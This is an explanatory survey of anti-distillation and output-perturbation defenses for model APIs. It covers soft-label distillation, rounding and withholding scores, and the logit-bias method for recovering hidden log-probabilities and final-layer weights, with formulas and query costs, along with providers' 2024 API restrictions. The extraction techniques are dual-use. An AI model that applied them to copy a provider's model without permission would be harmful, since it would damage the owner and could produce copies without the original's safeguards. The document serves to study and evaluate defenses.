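# Output perturbation and anti-distillation defenses for model APIs

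## What does a model's API give away, and what must a defense change?

Distillation is the training of one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies openly distill their own models, mostly to make small, cheap versions of large ones. But when a company sells access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which customers' programs use to send prompts and receive answers, strangers can collect enough outputs to train a student without permission. Anti-distillation defenses are measures a provider takes at the API to make such copying fail or cost more. Many are forms of output perturbation, which means deliberately changing the answers so that they make worse training data. An older and wider literature on "model extraction" covers both imitating a model's behavior and stealing its parameters through queries.

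Providers object to unauthorized distillation on commercial and safety grounds. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic argues that distillation lets rivals gain capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. It also argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. The loss of safeguards is also the main argument in *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

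### Scores, probabilities and soft labels

A classifier, such as a program that names the object in a photograph, computes a raw score for every class it knows. Engineers call these scores logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising $T$ flattens the distribution. The log-probability of class $i$ is $\log q_i$, which at $T=1$ equals $z_i$ minus a constant that is the same for every class.

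Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave distillation its name, illustrate the idea with a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier will very rarely mistake it for a garbage truck, but it will mistake it for a carrot far more rarely still. With invented logits, the example looks like this:

| Class | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Log-probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 4 |
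|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 98.17% | −0.02 | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 1.80% | −4.02 | 24.5% |
| Carrot | −2 | 0.03% | −8.02 | 9.0% |

The hard label for this photograph is the single word "car", and the soft label is the full set of three probabilities. The soft label gives "truck" about 55 times the probability of "carrot". A student trained on the hard label can't learn from it that "truck" is the better wrong answer. Suppose the teacher returns 60% car, 39.9% truck and 0.1% carrot for a second photograph, of a boxy delivery van. The hard label is again "car", and only the soft label shows that the van is close to the border between cars and trucks. Without soft labels, a student would need many more labeled pictures to locate that border.

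Training consists of adjusting the student to reduce a loss. For distillation the usual loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities $q$ and the student's probabilities $p$:

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

With a hard label, $q$ is 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest, so the cross-entropy reduces to $-\log p_{\text{top}}$. Some papers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k q_k \log (q_k/p_k)$, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It differs from the cross-entropy only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so minimizing either one trains the same student. At $T=1$, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class $k$ is $p_k - q_k$. Training on a hard label therefore pushes the student's probabilities for truck and carrot toward zero, while training on the soft label pushes them toward 1.80% and 0.03%.

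A target as small as 0.03% hardly affects the loss, though, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of both models during training. At $T=4$ the carrot's target is 9.0%, which is large enough to matter. (Gradients from soft targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so they multiply that part of the loss by $T^2$ when they mix it with ordinary labels.) A copier using an API can do the same. Dividing the returned log-probabilities by $T$ and applying softmax again gives the same distribution as the logits would, because the two differ only by a constant that cancels in the softmax. An API that returns precise log-probabilities for every class therefore gives a copier everything this method needs from the teacher.

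Training on soft labels can greatly improve a smaller model. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one that made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every picture of a 3 from the smaller network's training set. It still recognized 98.6% of the test 3s after they raised one bias term by an amount tuned on the test set. It had learned about the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits.

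### Copying from text alone

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. At each step it computes a logit for every token, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In principle a student could match the teacher's probabilities at every position, but *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that few deployed models now expose log-probabilities. A copier can copy a model without them.

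The method dates from work on machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences, where earlier work had matched one word at a time. The exact loss is a sum over every possible sentence, which no computer can carry out. They replaced it with a three-step recipe: train a teacher, have it translate the training set, and train the student on those translations as if they were ordinary data. The third step uses the ordinary training loss for text,

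$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the input and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's output. No teacher probability appears in it.

Training a student on the teacher's chosen translation beat word-by-word matching on English-to-German translation and did about equally well on Thai-to-English, even though for German and English the chosen translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. A student with half the layers and half the units per layer roughly matched its teacher. Kim and Rush also note that a student could train on random samples from the teacher, since the full sequence-level loss is the average of $-\log p$ over such samples. A chat API returns sampled text, so a copier can still estimate this loss when the provider withholds probabilities. The estimate is noisier, but the copier can reduce the noise by sending more queries.

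Fine-tuning on generated text is now the normal way to distill a language model. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), made its small reasoning models by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 samples, most of them from its own large model. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The same base model scored 47.0% when trained instead with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and training reinforces the correct ones. By contrast, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in nearly all their comparisons, and that distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. Their teacher had at most 14 billion parameters and DeepSeek's had several hundred billion,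 which may account for much of the disagreement. Both results give a copier with access to a strong teacher good reason to train on its text.

The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. In the loss above, every token is a training target, so a worked solution of three hundred tokens supplies three hundred targets, where a bare answer supplies two or three. The targets in a worked solution also show how to break the problem down. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found that a three-billion-parameter student scored 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, after training on full traces and 5.2% after training on final answers only. Part of that gap is probably an artifact, because fine-tuning on bare answers trains a student to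 skip the working, which hurts it on multi-step problems regardless of its earlier ability. The gap was still wide on MATH, a harder set, where one student scored 44.2% with traces and 10.4% without. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) that extracted reasoning can reveal information that the final answer leaves out.

### The trade-off curve

A defender wants the student to do badly and the customer to notice nothing. Ma and colleagues write this as two inequalities:

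$$\text{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \text{Acc}(S_{\text{defended}}) > \delta$$

$$\text{Acc}(T) - \text{Acc}(T_{\text{defended}}) \le \epsilon$$

$S_{\text{clean}}$ is a student trained on the original outputs, and $S_{\text{defended}}$ is a student trained on the altered ones. $T$ is the teacher without the defense, and $T_{\text{defended}}$ is the teacher with it. The margin $\delta$ should be large and $\epsilon$ should be small.

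Most defenses have adjustable strength, so researchers usually plot a curve. The horizontal axis shows the teacher's accuracy under the defense, as a measure of utility, and the vertical axis shows the accuracy of a student trained on those same outputs. With no defense, both accuracies are high and the point lies at the upper right. Strengthening the defense moves it down and to the left. The provider wants the student's accuracy to fall steeply before the teacher's has fallen much. A horizontal line usually marks the undistilled baseline, which is the student's accuracy before any training on the teacher's outputs. If the student ends up below that line, distillation has made it worse.

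Any method that makes a teacher's answers worse also lowers the accuracy of students trained on them. A provider could do this by returning wrong answers half the time or by raising the sampling temperature until the text becomes incoherent. A drop in student accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a defense until someone compares it with the drop that plain degradation causes at the same teacher accuracy. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Antidistillation Sampling* for their method, which biases the teacher's choice of tokens toward ones likely to harm a student. Raising the temperature pushed the student below the undistilled baseline only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%, while antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher still at 70%.

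A teacher accuracy of 70% is still a large drop from the nearly 90% it scores undefended on GSM8K. The trade-off persists in newer work. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALA, a small add-on module trained to shift the teacher's logits. In one set of GSM8K runs, increasing CALA's strength lowered the teacher's accuracy from 89.7% to 65.1% and the student's from 55.5% to 34.2%, so paying customers lost slightly more accuracy than the copier did. CALA's advantage is that it hurts the student more at the same teacher accuracy. With the teacher at 89.7%, the student reached 55.5% under CALA and 61.0% under antidistillation sampling. CALA also beat plain temperature sampling on GSM8K, though the margins between the methods were narrower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

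How much of the curve matters depends on how much accuracy loss customers will tolerate. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% relative loss of teacher accuracy would probably keep a provider from deploying a defense. If they are right, only the right-hand edge of these plots matters in practice, which in the GSM8K runs is roughly the part above 80% teacher accuracy. The milder CALA settings in that range left students at about 51% to 56% accuracy.

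Both axes are also simplifications. Benchmark accuracy measures only part of utility, since a customer may want to read the reasoning as well. Dao and colleagues found defended traces that reached the right answer through meaningless tokens and sudden switches of language, which they call "anti-distillation hacking", and they argue that evaluations should score fluency too. The student's accuracy depends on how the copier works. The curve for a copier who asks each question once and trains on every response may look quite different from the curve for one who retries, filters or trains further.

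### Where a defense can act

A provider can intervene at each stage of producing and delivering an answer. It can retrain the weights so that the model's ordinary outputs are poor training data for another model. It can alter or round the scores before they leave the server. It can change how tokens are chosen during generation, as antidistillation sampling does, or have a second model rewrite the finished text, as Ma and colleagues do. It can restrict what it shows, for instance by hiding the reasoning trace or returning only a summary. It can also limit queries through quotas, rate limits and prices. These categories can overlap. CALA, for example, adds trained weights that affect only the scores.

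Watermarking instead plants a pattern in the model's text so that the owner can later recognize a student model trained on it. The definition Ma and colleagues use requires the watermark to leave the student's accuracy almost unchanged.

A defense can only affect copiers who use the part of the API it changes. For example, rounding the probabilities does not hinder someone who fine-tunes on text. Features that look like conveniences also matter, such as prefill, which lets the caller write the first words of the model's answer. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defense means little unless it specifies which such options are available.

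Defenses that change the weights, scores, tokens, text or display normally treat each response by itself, which makes it difficult to tell copiers from other users. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a request for a mathematical proof, which a researcher may want for a paper and a copier may want as training data for theorem-proving. The two prompts can be identical, and leaving out steps harms both people. The difference may become visible across thousands of queries, which makes defenses that look at usage in bulk attractive. But a copier can spread those queries over many accounts, and the provider then has to work out which accounts belong together.

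## How far does rounding or withholding a classifier's scores slow copying?

A provider's simplest defense is to round a classifier's probabilities, return only the highest few, or return the top label alone. This requires no retraining and leaves the top answer unchanged. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) measured how much protection it gives. The paper studied the prediction services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML offered at the time, all of which returned precise probabilities along with the label.

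### Solving for the weights

A logistic regression is a yes-or-no classifier with one weight for each input feature, plus a bias. With a single feature $x$, the probability of "yes" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wx+b)}}$$

Anyone who knows $p$ can undo the curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = wx+b$$

The right-hand side is linear in the two unknowns, so each query gives the copier one linear equation. Two queries at different values of $x$ are enough to solve for both unknowns. Suppose the true weight is 2 and the true bias is −1. At $x=0$ the API returns 0.269 (0.26894… in full), which the second formula turns into −1, so $b=-1$. At $x=1$ it returns 0.731, which becomes 1, so $w=2$. A model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so copying it takes $d+1$ queries.

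Now suppose the API rounds to one decimal. It returns 0.3 and 0.7, and the same calculation gives a weight of 1.69 and a bias of −0.85. More queries shrink the error:

| Scores | Queries | Estimated weight | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2, at x = 0 and 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| One decimal | 2, at x = 0 and 1 | 1.69 | −0.85 |
| One decimal | 5, at x = −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 2.10 | −1.05 |
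| One decimal | 24, searching for jumps | 2.00 | −1.00 |

In the third row the copier fits a straight line through five points, and the rounding errors partly cancel. The last row uses a better method, a binary search for the inputs where the rounded score jumps. The score jumps from 0.2 to 0.3 where the true probability $p$ is exactly 0.25, and from 0.7 to 0.8 where it is exactly 0.75, so at each jump the copier knows $p$ precisely again. The copier starts with an interval that contains a jump, queries the midpoint, keeps the half that still contains the jump, and repeats. Ten halvings of an interval of length 1 locate the jump to within a thousandth. Two such searches recover both numbers to within about 0.002.

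If the API returns only the label, the output jumps just once, at $p=0.5$. Here that happens at $x=0.5$, which shows that $b/w=-0.5$ but doesn't determine $b$ or $w$ separately. The copy can then give the same label as the original for every input, but its confidence scores may differ.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. They also copied a digit recognizer they had trained on Amazon's service, using 650 queries that cost seven cents. BigML already rounded its scores to five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. When the researchers rounded the scores of multiclass regressions to four or five decimals, the attack worked just as well. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than their attack that used only labels.

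Withholding the scores entirely had a much larger effect. The table gives average query counts:

| Model under attack | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Softmax regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 |

The label-only copies were also close to perfect, matching the original on more than 99.9% of inputs for the softmax regressions and about 99.2% of test inputs for the neural networks. For two-class models, a copier needed only 827 queries to reach 99% agreement.

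Rounding worked best on decision trees, which sort an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf has a label and a confidence value, and a value as precise as 0.93172 can identify the leaf. The copier changes one feature at a time and notes when the confidence value changes, which reveals the tests inside the tree. Rounding gives different leaves the same value. On four of the six classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack. On the other two, the attack kept working until the values were rounded to two decimals.

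Small neural networks can leak their exact weights in a related way. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, computes a function made of linear pieces. An attack that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published in 2020 finds the boundaries between these pieces from minute differences in the output. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found that even very fine rounding stopped this attack completely. They then wrote a new attack that recovered the networks by counting how many rounding steps the output crosses over a longer distance. Coarser rounding mostly defeated the new attack too, while changing the outputs by only a few parts in a million. So rounding may protect exact weights with little change to the outputs, though the networks in these tests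 were tiny. A copier who only wants the model's behavior doesn't need the weights, and can train a student model on whatever the API still returns.

### Training a student on truncated scores

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, distilled image classifiers without knowing their training data or internal design, using pictures from a large general collection as queries. With 60,000 queries, Orekondy and colleagues brought a student to 75.4% accuracy on a task with 256 object classes, where the teacher scored 78.8%. They also tested students on reduced outputs:

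| What the teacher returned | Student's accuracy, relative to training on full scores |
|---|---|
| All scores, rounded to two decimals | 0.99 |
| Top five scores | 0.96 |
| Top two scores | 0.91 |
| Top label only | 0.76–0.84 |

Rounding the scores barely reduced the copy's accuracy, and neither did returning only five of the 256 scores. Returning only the label reduced accuracy at every query budget tested, but a copy with roughly 80% of full accuracy may still be good enough for some purposes. In the same study, copies made with $30 of queries to a commercial face-analysis API, which returned probabilities, reached 76% to 82% of the API's performance.

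*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reported larger accuracy losses from hard labels, up to 30.5% for existing attacks, and introduced a way to recover some of that accuracy. The copier finds the region of a picture that its student relies on, masks it and sends the picture again. If the teacher's label changes, the new label gives the copier some of the information about other classes that the API had withheld. Together with a second technique that reduces overfitting, this raised accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier label-only attacks, using up to 30,000 queries.

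### Newer tests

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that withholding scores now barely protects some classifiers. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that sorts small photographs into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset with 64.0% accuracy. A student trained only on the teacher's labels reached 60.5%. Students trained on the full scores reached 60.5% in one run and 61.0% in another.

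*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) tests a different defense but includes a label-only copier for comparison. Its figures imply that on CIFAR-100 this copier came within about 0.3 percentage points of one given full, undefended scores, and that on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the two did equally well.

Their measurements also suggest why. Well-trained classifiers are overconfident. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's median top probability was above 0.99999, and the other nine classes together received less than one part in a million. Rounding such an output to five decimals produces a hard label, but a student trained at temperature 1 loses almost nothing, because the output was practically a hard label already. Rounding does stop a copier from raising the temperature to amplify the tiny probabilities, since a score of zero stays zero at any temperature. The informative scores belong to a minority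 of ambiguous pictures. For 13.4% of CIFAR-100 inputs, the top class was less than 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. Such a picture might have scores of 0.55 and 0.35, which survive rounding to two decimals. This may be why two-decimal rounding did so little in Orekondy and colleagues' tests.

The older and newer label-only results probably differ because the copiers used different kinds of pictures. In the 2019 and 2021 experiments, the copier's images came from a different collection than the teacher's training data, and many showed things outside the teacher's classes. *Black-Box Dissector* gives an example in which a bird classifier assigned a picture 13.6% for one species and 11.7% for another, so the top label alone omits most of the information in the response. In both 2026 experiments, the copier had pictures of the same kind as the teacher's training data, for which the top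 label usually contains most of the information.

Suitable pictures have become easier to obtain. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran 180 configurations of label-only attack against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with budgets of 1,000 to 45,000 queries. Some configurations used only images generated by Stable Diffusion, with no real photographs. Those configurations performed about as well as earlier attacks without real data, which had needed a hundred times as many queries.

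Scores are still useful to a copier. Oliynyk and colleagues note that all the earlier papers they reviewed that compared probabilities with labels found probabilities more useful. The advantage also appears in newer work with small query budgets. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), a student reached 88.8% on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries to a teacher that scored 93.9%, and soft labels gave better results than hard ones.

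### Measuring the protection in queries

Rounding and truncation reduce the information in each response. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. A probability rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values and carries at most 6.7 bits, while one rounded to five decimals carries at most 16.6. A copier can compensate by sending more queries, so the natural measure of protection is how many times more queries the copier needs. Withholding the scores multiplied the number of queries needed by 50 to 100 for Tramèr and colleagues' regressions. The CIFAR-100 student in Wang and colleagues' experiment needed about the same number with or without the scores.

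Copying can be cheap even when withholding scores greatly multiplies the number of queries needed. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, the 26,000 label-only queries to copy an average softmax regression would have cost $2.60.

The extra queries have to differ from the earlier ones. Rounding is deterministic, so the same picture always returns the same digits, whereas repeating a query can average away random noise. A copier with few distinct inputs may therefore struggle even with plenty of money. It can create more inputs by masking or otherwise altering its pictures, as *Black-Box Dissector* does, but an altered copy usually adds less information than a new picture.

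Falsifying the scores while keeping the top label correct also gives a provider only limited protection, because a copier can discard the scores and train on the labels alone.

### Who needs the missing digits?

Many customers would lose nothing from rounding. An app that tags holiday photographs uses only the top label. Tramèr and colleagues point out that other applications may need confidence values, but at lower precision. A moderation system that sends every case scored below 0.90 to a human reviewer needs only two decimals.

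The missing digits matter more to customers who work with small probabilities or close comparisons. For a bank, a 0.4% chance of fraud on a $10,000 transfer is an expected loss of $40. Rounding the probability to two decimals makes both it and the expected loss zero. A search tool that ranks thousands of documents by score would get long runs of ties. Someone who multiplies the probabilities from several classifiers has a worse problem, because a single score rounded to zero makes the whole product zero.

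Returning only the label affects a much larger group than rounding does. The moderation system could work with rounded scores, but without any scores it could not pick out the uncertain cases for its reviewers.

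## What did language-model providers gain by restricting log-probabilities?

A language model makes a classifier's choice once per token. GPT-4 picks from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so a 300-token answer involves some 30 million probabilities, and the provider has to decide how many of them to send with the text. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" 80%, "Sydney" 15% and "located" 3% (the numbers are invented). An API could return any of the following for that token:

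| What the API returns | Example | What a student can train on |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Canberra | A hard label |
| The chosen token's log-probability | Canberra −0.22 | A hard label and the teacher's confidence in it |
| The top k log-probabilities, here with k = 3 | Canberra −0.22, Sydney −1.90, located −3.51 | 98% of the soft label |
| The whole vocabulary | About 100,000 values | The full soft label |

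A student can train on a partial list by treating everything outside it as one extra class.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, knew of no commercial API that returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, think the likely reason is that full outputs are large and expensive to send. Both papers showed that a caller could still compute the missing values by combining the top-k list with the logit bias setting.

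### How logit bias exposed the missing probabilities

Logit bias lets a caller add a number to a token's logit before sampling. OpenAI documents a range from −100, which should ban the token, to 100, which should force it. Developers use it to block unwanted words or keep answers within a fixed format. Before March 2024, OpenAI's API computed the returned log-probabilities after adding the bias, so a caller could push any token into the top k and read a log-probability for it.

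That value belongs to the biased distribution, and the caller has to convert it back. Let $R$ be the token that the model ranks first without any bias, and let $i$ be a token too unlikely to make the list. Softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, which is $S$ without the bias and $S'$ with a bias of $B$ on token $i$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{S},\quad p_R=\frac{e^{z_R}}{S},\quad p'_i=\frac{e^{z_i+B}}{S'},\quad p'_R=\frac{e^{z_R}}{S'}$$

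The caller knows neither sum, but both cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_R}=e^{B}\,\frac{p_i}{p_R}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the missing value:

$$\log p_i=\log p'_i-\log p'_R-B+\log p_R$$

The caller gets $\log p_R$ from an ordinary query, gets $\log p'_i$ and $\log p'_R$ from the biased query, and knows $B$ because they chose it. In the Australian example, suppose the caller adds 10 to the logit of "Melbourne" and the API returns log-probabilities of −0.374 for "Melbourne" and −1.387 for "Canberra". The formula gives −0.374 + 1.387 − 10 − 0.223 = −9.210, a probability of 0.01%.

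With a top-five list, each call can cover four tokens and the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 calls. For a model priced like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated $512 for 4,096 full distributions, or about 12 cents each. (OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different values for the same query, and allowing for that raised the estimate to $2,724.)

Twelve cents per distribution is cheap for someone who needs a few thousand, but a distiller would want one for every token of training text, and a million tokens would cost about $125,000. Finlayson and colleagues also found a shortcut that needs only about 800 calls per distribution after the first few thousand distributions, which would cut the cost to roughly $4,000. Real costs would be higher, because each call has to resend the text so far. A distiller had little reason to pay for full distributions,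 since the top five log-probabilities already came with each response.

### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

The trick was more useful against the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues used it to reconstruct the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, which prompted the providers to act. According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the vulnerable services in December 2023. Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited queries that combined log-probabilities with logit bias. Anthropic did not offer logit bias, so its models were never vulnerable to this attack.

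OpenAI's change separated logit bias from the returned log-probabilities. In a forum thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer reported that the bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the log-probabilities, so promoting a token no longer added it to the returned list. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, callers could by then get the top 20 log-probabilities, up from five. A distiller could therefore get more soft-label data per response than before the change.

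The attack became more expensive but remained possible, because logit bias is enough by itself. A caller can raise the bias on "Melbourne" until the model picks it over "Canberra". That happens at a bias of 8.99, which is the difference between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues measured what several such methods cost:

| What the caller can see and set | Queries per logit | Precision recovered |
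|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, wide choice of bias | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| Top log-probability only, bias of 0 or −1 | 1 | 6.1 bits |
| No log-probabilities, wide choice of bias | 3.7 | 18 bits |

The method in the middle row measures the probability of "Sydney" indirectly. Lowering the logit of "Sydney" by 1 raises the probability of "Canberra" from 80% to 88.4%, and a user can calculate the probability of "Sydney" from the size of that increase.

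Finlayson and colleagues conclude that removing log-probabilities would not, in theory, prevent attackers from recovering full outputs, but removing logit bias would, since nobody knew how to recover them without it. They warn that removing logit bias would take away a useful feature. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve one of its main uses and still block the attack. They also consider adding noise to the logits, but note that this could make the model less useful.

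### Which models still return log-probabilities?

OpenAI restricted log-probabilities more broadly for reasoning models. A developer in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that OpenAI had not offered them for any reasoning model, starting with the first, o1-preview. Some later models returned them when the caller turned reasoning off. Developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported getting them this way from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, although several models returned a server error when developers requested two or more alternatives per token.

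The same rule applies to the GPT-6 family. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists log-probabilities as unsupported unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they never return log-probabilities. The September 3 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra, and the November 17 entry for GPT-6.2 announces no change. For models that support the feature, the reference page for OpenAI's main API, *Create a model response*, describes an optional field containing the log-probability of each output token and a list of the top alternatives.

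In July 2025, Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but it later withdrew them from its 3.X models. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes a developer who had been requesting the top five log-probabilities from previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, then began to get an error. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, and was told that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but another developer had lost them on that model overnight (*Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*).

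| Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Developers' reports conflict |

The evidence for Google's models is weaker than for OpenAI's, since it comes from forum posts.

Fear of copying may not explain all of these restrictions. Libon and colleagues attribute them to extraction risks, which fits the changes of March 2024. But Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI sixteen months after those changes, when the attack was already well known. The rule in OpenAI's guide that removes log-probabilities also removes the temperature setting, so the restriction may be partly due to how the company runs its reasoning models. Neither the guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason.

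### Attacks that need the numbers

Some attacks need only an ordinary top-20 list, so the 2024 change did not stop them. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to identify which number format a model uses internally. Log-probabilities are logits shifted by a shared constant, so the researchers searched for a shift that turns all 20 values back into numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and GPT-4o a 16-bit format. Rounding the returned values would probably defeat this method, since it relies on their last digits.

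A model's highest logits can also leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained small classifiers on them to predict attributes that the query had not asked about. With only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 examples, the predictions still beat chance. Finlayson and colleagues mention a related attack that reconstructs hidden prompts from a model's outputs. Withdrawing log-probabilities blocks the first two attacks and, where logit bias is also unavailable, makes the third much harder.

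How much harm these restrictions prevent is debatable. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers had no need to change their APIs. They wrote that knowing a model's internal dimensions does not help a competitor improve its own model, and that full outputs let customers check whether a provider has quietly altered the model. Carlini and colleagues favored mitigations, but they too saw no immediate practical consequence of learning one layer and left open whether such attacks were a greater threat than distillation. Both papers support the view that the 2024 restrictions protected some trade secrets but very little of the models' capabilities.

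### What are soft labels worth to a language-model student?

Withdrawing log-probabilities also keeps soft labels from student models. In principle this only makes copying less efficient, since a copier can compensate by collecting more samples. To estimate a 15% probability for "Sydney" with a standard error of two percentage points, a copier would need about 320 sampled answers, while a list of the top three tokens with their log-probabilities gives the figure in one response.

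Resampling is harder in the middle of an answer because the copier has to make the model continue from the same words each time. Prefill allows this, but Libon and colleagues note that Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Copiers can still sample whole answers without it.

A student model seldom needs precise probabilities for any one position, because its training data includes many similar contexts. Many tokens are also nearly certain. When the teacher gives one token 99%, the sampled token carries almost the same training signal as the full distribution, much as it does with an overconfident image classifier. Soft labels should therefore help most at uncertain positions, and they should matter more to someone copying the model with few prompts than to someone with millions.

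The experimental evidence is thin. In Kim and Rush's translation experiments, training on the teacher's plain text worked about as well as training on word-by-word soft labels, or better. But the models were small ones from 2016, and the soft labels were applied to the original reference translations, so the training text differed as well as the labels. A clean test would be to train two students on the same teacher-written answers and give only one of them the log-probabilities.

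Recent work on defenses mostly leaves out log-probabilities. Of the seven evaluations that Libon and colleagues compare, six give the copier only text. Their own experiments also exclude log-probabilities, because using them would have meant changing how the student trains. It is therefore uncertain how much restricting log-probabilities hinders copiers of current models, though the reasons above suggest that the effect is modest for anyone with plenty of prompts.

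Soft labels also have practical drawbacks for a copier. They refer to the teacher's tokens, so a student with a different tokenizer can't use them without a conversion step, though it can still train on text. The GPT-6 models that still offer soft labels do so only with reasoning turned off, which usually means weaker answers on hard problems. DeepSeek's small reasoning models learned from generated text alone, and a copier who uses the same method loses nothing when an API stops returning log-probabilities.

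## Can altered scores mislead a copier without misleading users?

A provider can also alter the scores it returns so that they stay accurate enough for customers but become bad training targets. Most research on this concerns image classifiers that return a score for every class.

Most papers limit the changes by capping the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and returned scores and can't exceed 2 for probabilities. Some also require the top label to stay the same. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 0.7 for "car", 0.2 for "truck" and 0.1 for "carrot", and the API returns 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The top label is still "car", and the L1 distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

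Suppose also that the student has learned nothing yet and gives each class one third. Training moves its logits in proportion to the target score minus the student's own probability:

| Target | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | +0.367 | −0.133 | −0.233 |
| Returned scores | +0.167 | −0.233 | +0.067 |

The angle between the two rows measures how far the altered scores turn the student off course. Its cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two rows:

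$$\cos\theta=\frac{0.0767}{0.455\times 0.294}\approx 0.573,\qquad \theta\approx 55^\circ$$

The student still learns to answer "car", but it also learns that a carrot is a better guess than a truck.

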